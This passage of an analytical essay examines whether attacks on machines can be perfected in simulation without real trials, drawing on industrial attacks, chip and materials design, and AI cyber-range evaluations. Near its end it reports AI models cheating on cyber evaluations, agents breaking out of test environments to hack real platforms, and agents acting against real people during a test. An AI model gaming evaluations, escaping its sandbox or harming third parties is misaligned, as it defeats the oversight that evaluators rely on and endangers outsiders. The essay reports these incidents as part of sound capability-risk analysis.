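Public accounts of attacks on industrial systems often mention testing on physical equipment. Stuxnet damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme but did not stop the programme, and The New York Times reported in 2011 that its makers had tested it on similar equipment. After an attack cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours in 2015, the SANS Institute and a North American industry body concluded that the attackers had probably tested part of the attack on their own equipment. The security company Dragos concluded that a second attack in Ukraine, in 2016, caused a much smaller disruption than its makers had intended.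 In 2017, attackers exposed themselves by accidentally shutting down an industrial plant, even though, the security company FireEye inferred, they had tested their software on hardware that was hard to obtain.

These cases suggest that skilled attackers value physical rehearsal and can still fail after it. They do not prove that rehearsal is necessary, because an attacker who has the equipment will probably test on it even if simulation might have been enough. The evidence for rehearsal is also mostly indirect.

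There are very few known cases, and they may be the clumsy ones. A successful attack that looked like an ordinary fault might never appear in the record, and neither would a plan that someone abandoned after it failed in simulation. The attackers were also people, so their record is a poor guide to what a much more capable AI could do. Even if we had four randomly chosen attacks and none had relied on simulation alone, the true share that did could still be as high as 53 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

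## Chips and materials: how often simulated designs work when made

The fourth premise is that what a search finds in simulation works at the first real attempt. Too few attacks are on record to show how often this happens, but chipmakers and materials scientists routinely simulate a design, make it and measure the result. Their results are relevant evidence, although they want their designs to work and an attacker wants something to fail.

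### Three levels of chip simulation

A modern processor contains billions of transistors, and no computer can simulate the physics of all of them at once. Engineers choose a simulator based on how much detail they need.

| Level | What the simulator calculates | What engineers can simulate | What it mostly leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Ones and zeros, often once per tick of the chip's clock | A whole processor running a program | Voltages and heat |
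| Circuit | Voltages and currents over time | An amplifier or a block of memory | How charge moves inside each transistor |
| Device | The movement of charge through a transistor | One or a few transistors | The rest of the chip |

Device simulation is so slow that engineers often train a faster model to imitate it. *Efficient Automatic Design of a 2D TMD FET* describes a model trained on 300 simulated transistors and then used to generate 30,000 more examples. A second model was trained on those examples to predict a suitable transistor shape from the desired performance. The extra examples make the search faster but add no new information about real transistors.

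Logic simulation predicts real chips well because logic circuits correct small errors. Suppose a circuit reads anything below 0.3 volts as a zero and anything above 0.7 volts as a one. If the simulator predicts 0.05 volts and the real value is 0.10, the next gate still reads a zero and sends out a clean signal. Every gate does this, so small errors don't build up.

In an analogue circuit, such as a radio amplifier or a sensor, the exact voltage carries the information, so an error of 0.05 volts passes to the next stage. An 11-bit converter, which turns a voltage into a number, has to distinguish 2,048 levels. Over a range of 1.8 volts, these levels are less than a thousandth of a volt apart. Stray electrical coupling between neighbouring wires can shift a voltage by more than that.

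An industry executive quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mixed Messages Complicate Mixed-Signal* puts first-time success 10 to 15 per cent lower for chips with analogue circuits than for purely digital ones. The most accurate simulation of such a chip covers every transistor and stray effect, but it is slow, so engineers replace many of the analogue parts with simplified models. They then have to check that these models behave like the real circuits. They also test the detailed models against measurements of real silicon, so even a chip that works first time depends partly on earlier physical experiments.

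For logic, the problem is instead the number of cases. Even a perfectly accurate simulator can miss a fault if nobody simulates the case that triggers it. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and checking them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years. A mathematical proof can cover every pair at once, but proving that a whole processor and its software will always behave correctly is much harder.

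### How often the first silicon works

Designers send a finished chip layout to a factory, which makes a set of masks, the stencils used to print the circuit. If the chip then needs changes, the factory has to make new masks, and engineers call the new version a respin. According to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* (2025), a set of masks for one of the most advanced processes costs tens of millions of dollars. Companies therefore have a strong reason to get the design right in simulation.

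Siemens, which sells chip-design software, has surveyed the industry for many years with the Wilson Research Group. The survey counts how many versions of a chip a project needs before production, and a project that needs only one has first-silicon success.

| Survey | Projects with first-silicon success |
|---|---|
| Typical of the 20 years before 2022 | About 30 per cent |
| 2022 | 24 per cent |
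| 2024 | 14 per cent |
| 2026 | 5 per cent |

The older figures come from Siemens' *Part 12*, and the newest from Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*. The fall since 2022 is hard to measure exactly because the survey changed how it recruited participants in 2024. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that earlier and later results therefore describe somewhat different groups. The 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same method. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* reports 320 participants working on custom chips, so 5 per cent is only about 16 people. Chance alone could easily account for a few percentage points, but probably not for the whole drop from 14 per cent.

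These figures count every chip that needs a second version, so they don't show that 95 per cent of new chips are useless. A chip that runs all its software but uses too much power counts the same as one that never starts. A respin is also little evidence that the simulator was wrong if the company planned it or changed its mind about what the chip should do. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, an executive at the design-software company Synopsys attributes 70 per cent of respins to design errors caused by changes in the specification, and adds that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins.

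A low success rate is also compatible with very accurate simulation, because a chip depends on so many things. Suppose a chip has 10,000 features that must all be right, and each has a 99.97 per cent chance of being right. If the features are independent, the chance that the chip works is 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A plan that depended on only ten equally reliable predictions would work 99.7 per cent of the time. Real features are not independent, but the example shows why the survey is weak evidence of how reliable a single prediction is.

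Siemens found in 2022 that logic or functional flaws were the most common cause of respins, and they were still a major cause in 2026. The logic simulator represents many of these flaws almost exactly, so more searching could have revealed them. This supports the view that designers miss many flaws they could have found, even when each mistake may cost them millions. Analogue problems are also common, and finding them in simulation depends much more on the simulator's accuracy. In 2022, they led to respins for nearly half of the designs with fewer than a million logic gates.

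Other failures appear only when the parts are combined. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips in which every block passes its own tests but the finished product fails under real operating conditions. The cause may be an assumption that two teams never wrote down, such as how the software will behave when the chip saves power.

Siemens warns against blaming the recent decline on any one cause. Chips now contain more processors and software, many participants work on especially complex AI chips, and some companies are designing chips for the first time. AI is already widespread but has not reversed the decline so far. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8 per cent of participants use AI to check designs beyond trial projects, but only 9 per cent use it broadly across the process.

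### Chips designed by AI

AI systems can now do most of the design work for a simple processor. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an AI agent that turned 219 words of requirements into a complete processor layout in 12 hours. In simulation, the processor ran at 1.48 gigahertz and was about as fast as a cheap laptop chip from 2011. The agent used ASAP7, a set of design rules that universities use for research. The rules are for a realistic but imaginary factory process, so nobody can manufacture this exact layout.

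Other projects have run AI-designed processors on FPGAs, chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture. Thompson evolved his circuit on the same kind of chip. Architect Labs announced in August 2026 that its AI had designed and checked Redwood, a chip for running AI models, in under two weeks from a specification written by two people. Redwood runs AI models on an FPGA, which is good evidence that its logic works. The company's comparison with a rival Nvidia chip is weaker evidence, because it uses measured performance for Nvidia's chip but projected performance for a manufactured Redwood.

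In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), AI agents improved a simple processor using 115 logic simulations and only four recorded runs on the physical board. They used the measurements from the board to guide further changes.

AI can also make a design look better in simulation by tuning it to the tests. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that an AI-designed processor called Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple conventional processor, but 3.83 times as much on 15 programs the AI had not tuned it for. Both figures predate manufacture. Frostbite kept most of its lead on the untuned programs, so the AI had found a real improvement within the simulation, but the first figure exaggerated it.

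Some AI-assisted chip designs have gone to a factory. In 2023, a team at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering won manufacturing for a chip it had designed in conversation with a language model. *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes a competition whose organisers submitted eleven designs for manufacture. Students wrote two with a language model, and mentors and professional engineers finalised the other nine. The model proposed logic, and each version had to pass conventional simulation and automated checks. The organisers stress that the model did not design a correct chip by itself.

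Analogue design shows more clearly how much a simulator can leave out. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, Yoshioka (2026) asked AI agents to design an 11-bit converter for a real factory process with publicly downloadable transistor models. Three agents worked separately, one with a summary of an existing design and two without. They designed the circuit as a diagram, drew the physical layout, then simulated it again with the stray effects of the wires included.

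All three converters met the specification as circuit diagrams but performed much worse once the simulator included the wires. The ratio of signal to noise and distortion fell by 8 to 13 decibels, making it roughly 7 to 20 times smaller. In one converter, tiny differences in the coupling between wires gave some bits of the output too much weight. The agent traced the problem, moved the components and predicted a ratio of 63.9 decibels for the new layout, close to the 63.6 that a full simulation gave.

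Yoshioka also found that the tool for calculating stray effects had treated coupling between two signal wires as coupling to the electrical ground. This error hid the problem by giving the agent's first layout a score of 67.0 decibels, slightly more than the diagram without any wires, when the correct figure was 57.7. A second AI agent, which Yoshioka had told not to trust the first one's results, helped to find the mistake. An AI can therefore catch some simulator errors by comparing one calculation with another, if the second includes what the first leaves out.

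Two of the agents eventually met the specification. The one that had the summary of an existing design finished first, in 19 hours, and its layout was much smaller than the others. All of these results come from simulation. The final simulations ignored electrical noise and the small random differences between transistors that manufacturing always produces, so a manufactured converter would probably perform somewhat worse.

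Radio engineers have gone further and built AI-designed circuits. *Deep Learning Based Inverse Designed Millimeter Wave Passives* describes a neural network, developed at Princeton University, that predicts how a flat metal shape on a chip will transmit and reflect radio waves. The network replaces a slow simulation, so a search can try many shapes that no engineer would draw. The team used it to design part of an amplifier that works from 30 to 100 gigahertz. Emir Ali Karahan and colleagues extended the approach to more complicated radio chips in 2024. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, said human designers still had to correct some of the AI's mistakes. Zhou, Chang and Widén (2026), in *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier with Pixelated Output Combiner*, used a similar approach for an amplifier that they built and measured. This is a favourable case for simulation because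 the laws of radio waves are well known and the shapes are simple and flat.

### Calculating the properties of a material

Chip designers can rely on transistor models that factories have already fitted to measurements. Predicting how a material that nobody has made will behave means starting from the Schrödinger equation, which describes how its electrons behave. This equation is impossible to solve exactly for almost any useful material.

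Electrons are hard to simulate exactly because each one affects all the others. Suppose a physicist describes space with a grid of 10 points in each direction, or 1,000 points in all. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom in table salt have 28 electrons between them, and a full description of those electrons needs a value for every combination of their positions. That is 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴ values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

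Density functional theory (DFT) avoids this by calculating only how densely the electrons fill each part of space. The density needs 1,000 values on the same grid, however many electrons there are. In principle, the density is enough to find the material's lowest energy exactly, but nobody knows the exact formula for the part of the calculation that covers how the electrons avoid one another. Physicists use approximations, and the results depend on which one they choose.

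The predicted band gap depends heavily on the simulation method. The band gap is the energy an electron needs to break free and carry current through a material, and it determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell can absorb. The simplest form of DFT often predicts a band gap less than half the real one. A method called GW is much more accurate but takes longer.

The computing time for simple DFT grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, and for GW roughly as the fourth power. Suppose DFT takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core computer, and the two methods differ only in how their computing time grows.

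| Electrons | Simple DFT | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

With a computer 1,000 times as fast, DFT could handle 10 times as many electrons in the same time, but GW only about 5.6 times as many. GW is also still an approximation, and in a 2006 comparison by Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues, a careful version of it was wrong by about 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide. An AI might find a better approximation, but it can't assume that a fast and accurate one exists for every property.

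Even an exact solution would describe only the material the physicist specified. A real piece of silicon contains impurities and defects, and its band gap depends on temperature and pressure. Predicting how a particular piece will behave requires measuring it first.

Learned models have improved the speed of these calculations more than their accuracy. A neural network trained on many DFT results can predict the forces between atoms thousands of times faster than DFT, and its computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms. It usually inherits DFT's errors. One exception is Skala, which Microsoft researchers presented in 2025. It uses a neural network for the unknown part of DFT and was trained on slower, more accurate calculations. For small molecules, it came close to their accuracy. Skala shows that AI can sometimes improve the approximation itself, though a crystal with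 defects is a harder case.

Materials scientists can work with imperfect calculations because they rarely need any particular prediction to be right. They can use a quick method to discard most of 10,000 candidates, use a slower one to narrow the rest to 20, and test those in a laboratory. If five of the 20 work, the search has been a great success, even though three-quarters of its final predictions were wrong.

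### From predicted crystals to real ones

In 2023, Google DeepMind's GNoME project used neural networks and DFT to predict 2.2 million new crystal structures, including about 381,000 that it rated as the most stable. A crystal is stable in this sense if no combination of other known materials with the same atoms has a lower energy. The project reported that over 80 per cent of its neural network's best predictions were hits, but it counted a prediction as a hit if a DFT calculation matched it, whether or not anyone had made the material.

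Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. This is encouraging, but it doesn't give a success rate because nobody had tried to make most of the others. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of materials that were new, credible and useful. Many of the predicted crystals were small variations on known compounds, and some contained radioactive elements too rare for practical use.

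A-Lab, an automated laboratory in California, tried to make materials that computers had predicted. Its robots mixed and heated powders, and its software used X-rays to identify what had formed. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials (71 per cent) in 17 days. This seemed to be strong evidence that predicted materials can usually be made.

In 2024, Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials, partly because its software had misread the X-ray measurements. They thought that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the robots had probably made a known material with the same elements in a disordered arrangement. The calculation had predicted that each element would occupy its own regular positions, but in the real powder different elements were probably mixed at random over the same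 positions.

This kind of error is easy to explain. A standard DFT calculation describes a perfectly repeating crystal at absolute zero, but the robots heated their powders in a furnace, where disorder is more favourable. If two elements share a set of positions equally and at random, the disorder lowers the energy that decides which form is stable by up to

$$k_B T \ln 2$$

for each position, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At 1,000 kelvin, or about 730 °C, this is 0.06 electronvolts. Predictions of stability often depend on differences smaller than that. Physicists know how to include disorder, but it requires many more calculations, and a large search that leaves it out will make the same mistake again and again.

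MatterGen, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, generates a crystal to match a desired property instead of searching a list. The team asked for a material with a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. Their partners made one of the results, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and measured 169 gigapascals, about 15 per cent below the target. That is quite close for an engineer choosing candidates to develop, but a plan that needed at least 190 gigapascals would have failed.

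The two metals in the real crystal were again mixed at random. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt later argued that the compound had been known since the 1970s and was already in MatterGen's training data. If so, the measurement is still a fair test of the predicted stiffness, but it is poor evidence that MatterGen can invent new materials. One compound is also too few to give a success rate.

### Why laboratories automate experiments

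A-Lab's own figures show why its developers connected an AI to a furnace rather than relying on calculation alone. The laboratory tried 355 recipes, about six for each target, and only 37 per cent produced the intended material. By the developers' count, it still made 71 per cent of its targets because it could try several recipes for each. For some targets, all the initial recipes failed, and the software found one that worked by learning from the failures.

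If every recipe had the same independent 37 per cent chance of working, six attempts would succeed at least once 94 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts helped less than this because some targets were much harder than others. In the harder cases, the atoms often moved too slowly to form the crystal. A calculation of the final energy can't predict this, since it shows which arrangement has the lowest energy but not how long the atoms take to reach it.

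Testing a new recipe for a material costs little and gives a result within about a day, whereas making a new version of an advanced chip costs millions and takes months. This largely explains why chipmakers simulate so much before they build, and why materials scientists are willing to have a robot test recipes by making them. As robots make experiments cheaper, an AI has less reason to avoid experiments, so better AI may lead to more physical trials.

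Automated testing also weakens the safeguard of needing many live trials. In the earlier example based on the rover study, someone with a flawed simulator needed about 91 live trials for an even chance of finding a disturbance that worked. At A-Lab's rate of about 21 recipes a day, 91 trials would take less than five days. If they took place on a copy in a private laboratory, the owner of the real machine might never notice. But the searcher would still need the copy, the laboratory and people to supply and repair it, none of which a simulation requires. Automation also can't provide a copy of something unique, such as a national power grid.

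### Why making something work is a stricter test

We can't use the low success rates for new chips and materials to estimate how often an exploit would fail, because a design has to meet its whole specification, while an attacker may need only one failure. Yoshioka's third agent, which had neither an existing design nor a prescribed method, missed the required signal quality by 0.1 decibels under normal conditions. This counted as a failure even though a person using the converter might not notice the difference. The success rates are more relevant to an exploit that has to produce a precise effect.

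Little is known about how often a fault that appears in a chip simulator would also appear in the finished chip, because designers correct such faults before manufacture. A logic fault would probably almost always carry over, as long as the factory makes the same design that was simulated. This is much less certain for an analogue fault, since just adding the wires to the simulation greatly changed the performance of Yoshioka's converters.

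## Software copies and cyber ranges

A copy of a program is the program itself, whereas a simulated transistor is only a description of a real one. If someone downloads the delivery robot's route-planning software, they get the same instructions that are on the robot. The reality gap can therefore be almost zero, which makes software the most favourable case for finding exploits offline.

### Why a flaw in the copy is a real flaw

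Suppose the route planner freezes whenever a delivery list names the same room three times in a row. Someone who discovers this on a laptop can rerun the list to confirm the freeze and be almost certain that it will also happen on any robot with the same version and settings.

The copy also lets the searcher filter out false alarms. In the calculation based on the rover study, only live trials could separate the few disturbances that worked from thousands of false alarms. If the candidates were inputs to a program, the searcher could run them all on the copy, without the owner being able to know, and keep those that worked.

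A software copy is both a simulator and a replica. Testing on it takes only a computer, so the practical limits on trials with a physical replica hardly apply.

Some faults appear only occasionally because they depend on timing or on random numbers the program draws as it runs. The copy can show how often to expect such a fault, but not whether it will appear in a given run. If the planner freezes in 250 of 1,000 runs on the laptop, it should freeze about a quarter of the time on a robot in similar conditions.

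A software flaw can also affect many machines at once. A worn wheel affects one robot and a glossy floor affects one corridor, but a manufacturer may install the same route planner on 10,000 robots. Software flaws are therefore more relevant to large-scale harm, which requires many systems to fail together.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as a leap in finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it launched Project Glasswing, a programme worth more than $100 million in which companies used the model to secure their own software.

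Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence for each skill separately. To measure exploitation, the group combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a weakness into a working exploit. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

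The evidence on finding weaknesses was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing also funded much more searching, so an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE claimed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as examples.

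The hardest test was probably curl, a program for transferring data whose code many people and AI tools had already checked. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than earlier tools. One would expect this result if earlier searches had already removed most of the flaws.

Epoch AI still concluded that Mythos Preview had a practical advantage, because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. It attributed the lower number of false alarms partly to the model's skill at writing exploits, since an exploit that works on a copy of the software proves that the flaw is real. But an exploit that works in a physical simulator proves only that the simulated machine fails.

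Later models improved further. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, one of the harder benchmarks Epoch AI had used. In a separate test, it found two previously unknown flaws by itself.

### Settings and updates

Besides its programs, a working system has settings, user accounts and connections to other systems, which an outsider can't download. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, used several leading models to look for mistakes in the set-up of its own research platform. For less than £150, one model found a chain of five steps that would let an ordinary user reach other people's work. AISI thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

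This shows that AI can find weaknesses in settings as well as in code. But the models were examining AISI's own platform, with its permission. An outsider with copies of the same programs would have to guess how AISI had set them up. Suppose an exploit works only if five settings have the right values, and each has a 50 per cent chance of being right. The attacker can easily simulate all 32 combinations and find the vulnerable one, but there is only about a 3 per cent chance that the target uses it. The odds are much better if most owners keep the factory settings.

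Software also changes as developers fix vulnerabilities. In November 2026, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in one month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) also reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. Defenders can search the same copies as attackers, and AI speeds up the defenders' search too.

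An exploit that depends on several flaws goes out of date especially quickly. If each month every flaw has a 10 per cent chance of being fixed, a single flaw has a 53 per cent chance of lasting six months, but three independent flaws have only a 15 per cent chance of all lasting that long. An attacker who cannot check which version the target runs will not know whether the exploit still works.

Updates help only if owners install them, and many don't. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but none of them exploited new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AI was making these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. For many targets, attackers apparently don't need to discover new weaknesses, through simulation or otherwise.

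### Software that expects particular hardware

Many devices run firmware, which is software the manufacturer builds in. Firmware is harder to test offline because it depends on particular hardware. When the delivery robot starts up, its firmware might wait for a ready signal from the wheel sensors. A laptop has no wheel sensors, so the firmware would wait forever.

Researchers get around this with an emulator, a program that imitates the missing hardware. The main processor is usually easier to imitate, because its maker publishes what each instruction does. The sensors, radios and motor controllers vary from device to device, and often only their makers know exactly how they behave. Researchers can keep the firmware running by making up the responses it expects from these parts, but it may then do things it would never do on the real robot, or skip code that normally runs. So even with an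 exact copy of the program, a test can report flaws that the real robot doesn't have and miss real ones.

Emulation of simpler devices has improved considerably. In 2020, Mingeun Kim and colleagues reported that their emulator got the web pages of 79 per cent of 1,124 routers and cameras working, compared with 16 per cent for an earlier tool. That is a fairly low standard, since a camera's settings page can work without an emulated lens. Motor controllers are harder to emulate because their next action depends on the machine they control. If the emulated wheel doesn't slow down when the firmware brakes, the firmware will react to a situation that could not occur.

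AI may become good at writing emulators, since it can read manuals and examine how the firmware uses each component. But some details appear in neither. For example, the manual and firmware may not show that a sensor gives a wrong reading for the first tenth of a second, and someone would have to measure a real one to find out.

### What AISI's ranges contain and how it scores them

Cyber ranges show how well AI can attack a whole network rather than a single program. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, experts build each range as a simulated network with a chain of vulnerabilities. The model starts with network access and must work through the chain without human help.

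The Last Ones imitates a small company network, with about 20 computers in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, covers operational technology, the computers that control machinery. AISI counts the steps a model completes and the runs in which it reaches the end. In most tests, each run is limited to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes.

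The number of steps completed can understate what a model can do, because a model stuck on step 12 never gets to try step 13, even if it would find that step easy. AISI also notes that the score doesn't show whether a model lacked the skill for a step or lost track of a long plan.

No model had finished either range before April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* then reported that Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in three out of ten runs. At the end of that month, GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish it, in two out of ten runs according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later put GPT-5.5's count at three out of ten and reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished both ranges.

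AISI announced the newest result on 1 December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest range so far, which has much stronger security and no planted route for an attacker.

| Reported | Range | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (average of 16 steps out of 32) |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 (average of 22 steps) |
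| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

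Three successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the rise from three to six could be partly luck. A small improvement in reliability at each step also has a large effect on a model's chance of finishing a long chain. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3 per cent chance of success at each step to finish 30 per cent of its runs, and a 98.4 per cent chance to finish 60 per cent. But chance can't easily explain how, in eight months, the best models went from sometimes finishing an undefended network to reliably finishing a much more secure one.

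In July, AISI found that the best models anyone can download performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. This matters for offline discovery because no AI company can monitor a downloaded model running on a private computer. AISI estimated that a full run on a range cost about $46 with one such model and $1.19 with a weaker one.

### How the models solved Zero Energy

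Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design. The models had to gain control of the Windows computers in the research department. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

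The models received only the objective. AISI reported that they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. This is impressive evidence that they can do research, but they were experimenting on the network they were attacking. AISI uses a range as a simulation, but the range is the model's actual target, so the model can try something, watch what happens and try again.

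The result is therefore some evidence against the fifth premise, that a searcher needs no real feedback along the way. Even in an all-software environment, the strongest models spent many hours on trial and error. They had no copy of the network to study first, so the test doesn't show how well they would do on a first attempt with one.

An attacker with an exact copy of a network could run every experiment on the copy and carry out only the successful steps on the real one. But few outsiders could build such a copy, because it would need the right settings, accounts and software versions for every computer. They could collect these details by breaking into the real network, but that would itself be contact with the target.

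### What the ranges leave out

AISI's earlier ranges had no active defenders, meaning people or programs that watch for intruders and respond. They also lacked much of the security software that real companies use, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team to investigate what it found.

The lack of defenders in the ranges matters because trial and error leaves traces. Suppose each action on the network has a 1 per cent chance of leading a defender to notice and stop the intruder. An attacker who already knows the right 32 actions has a 72 per cent chance of completing them all. An attacker who needs 500 actions to discover the route has less than a 1 per cent chance. Offline preparation is therefore much more valuable when a network has defenders, but the ranges measure how well a model does when it can experiment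 freely.

Another evaluation suggests that evading defenders is harder for AI than breaking in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model averaged 100 per cent on tests of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tests of evasion, it scored 52 per cent, against the older model's 51. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily contradict the Zero Energy result, because the two organisations used different targets and no one was responding to alerts on AISI's range.

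Real defenders are not always effective either. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sent teams to break into two critical infrastructure organisations as a test. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that the teams gained extensive control at both, and that only one organisation detected and contained the first intrusion. An attacker might therefore be able to experiment extensively on some real networks without being caught.

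The range also differed from real networks in ways that could have made it easier or harder to attack. It had no real users, who make mistakes an attacker can exploit, and none of the old, forgotten equipment that accumulates in most organisations and often has known flaws. It also had no cloud services, which might help or hinder an attacker. AISI removed the models' usual safeguards, so the same models would refuse members of the public more often.

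Two of the differences resemble problems with physical simulators. AISI had to turn off a Windows security feature because it did not work well inside the range's virtual machines, so the simulation omitted a protection that many real computers have. A configuration mistake also gave the models a shortcut to the protected part of the network, much as faults in Sims's simulator helped his virtual swimmers. The analogy is imperfect because real networks also have configuration mistakes, while the faults that helped the swimmers existed only in the simulator.

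AI models also look for shortcuts in the tests. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A high score on a range is therefore good evidence of an attack capability only if somebody has checked how the model got that score.

A range that is meant to be offline may also fail to contain the models being tested. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents in an OpenAI evaluation spent several days in July 2026 hacking Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from four developers reached real systems during evaluations that summer, mostly using basic methods.

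One of AISI's tests had a similar problem that month, although AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose. The *Incident Report* from AISI says some of the agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that most testing could resume after it had tightened its control of internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran. Without such monitoring, an AI that seems to have found an exploit through simulation alone may have had feedback from live systems.

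### From computer access to physical damage

An attack on a machine may begin in software, but eventually a command has to move something. An offline copy of the machine becomes less exact at each stage between the software and the physical movement.

| Stage | For the delivery robot | How closely an offline copy can match |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computers | The program that assigns deliveries | Exactly, if the version and settings are known |
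| Firmware | The software that drives the wheels | Exact code, but with imitated hardware |
| Machinery | Motors, wheels and camera | Only as well as a physical model |
| Surroundings | Floors, doors and people | Only as well as a physical model and guesses about behaviour |

An attack can be no more reliable than its least reliable stage. If an attacker is 99 per cent sure of taking over the delivery program but only 40 per cent sure of how the robot will move on a wet floor, the attack has about a 40 per cent chance of working. Making the takeover certain would raise that chance by less than half a percentage point.

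Cooling Tower is AISI's cyber range for testing attacks on machinery. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking control systems, because it had got stuck among the ordinary computers. GPT-5.5 also got stuck there, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in May, which showed that an AI could complete the whole chain of steps in a simulated network. The result did not show what real machinery would have done, because a range can reproduce only the physical effects that its builders put into it.

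An attacker doesn't always need an accurate physical model. The robot's maker designed it so that a command to go to room 12 takes it there. Someone who controls the delivery program can therefore send the robot to the wrong room without simulating how it moves. Stopping the robot is even easier. A software exploit that uses only the machine's normal functions can cause physical disruption on the first attempt.

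Breaking a machine usually means pushing it outside its normal range, where its maker's assurances no longer apply and the attacker's simulator has probably never been checked against real behavior. Designers also add protection that doesn't depend on the main software. If a robot has a bumper switch that cuts the power to the motors directly, no command can override it, and an attacker who studied only the software might not know it exists.

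An attacker with access to the control computers can get better information about the machine. In the robot's case, the attacker could read its sensors, learn how the wheels respond and correct the physical model. But the attacker would be learning from the target itself, and a mistake could reveal the attack, as happened at the industrial plant in 2017.
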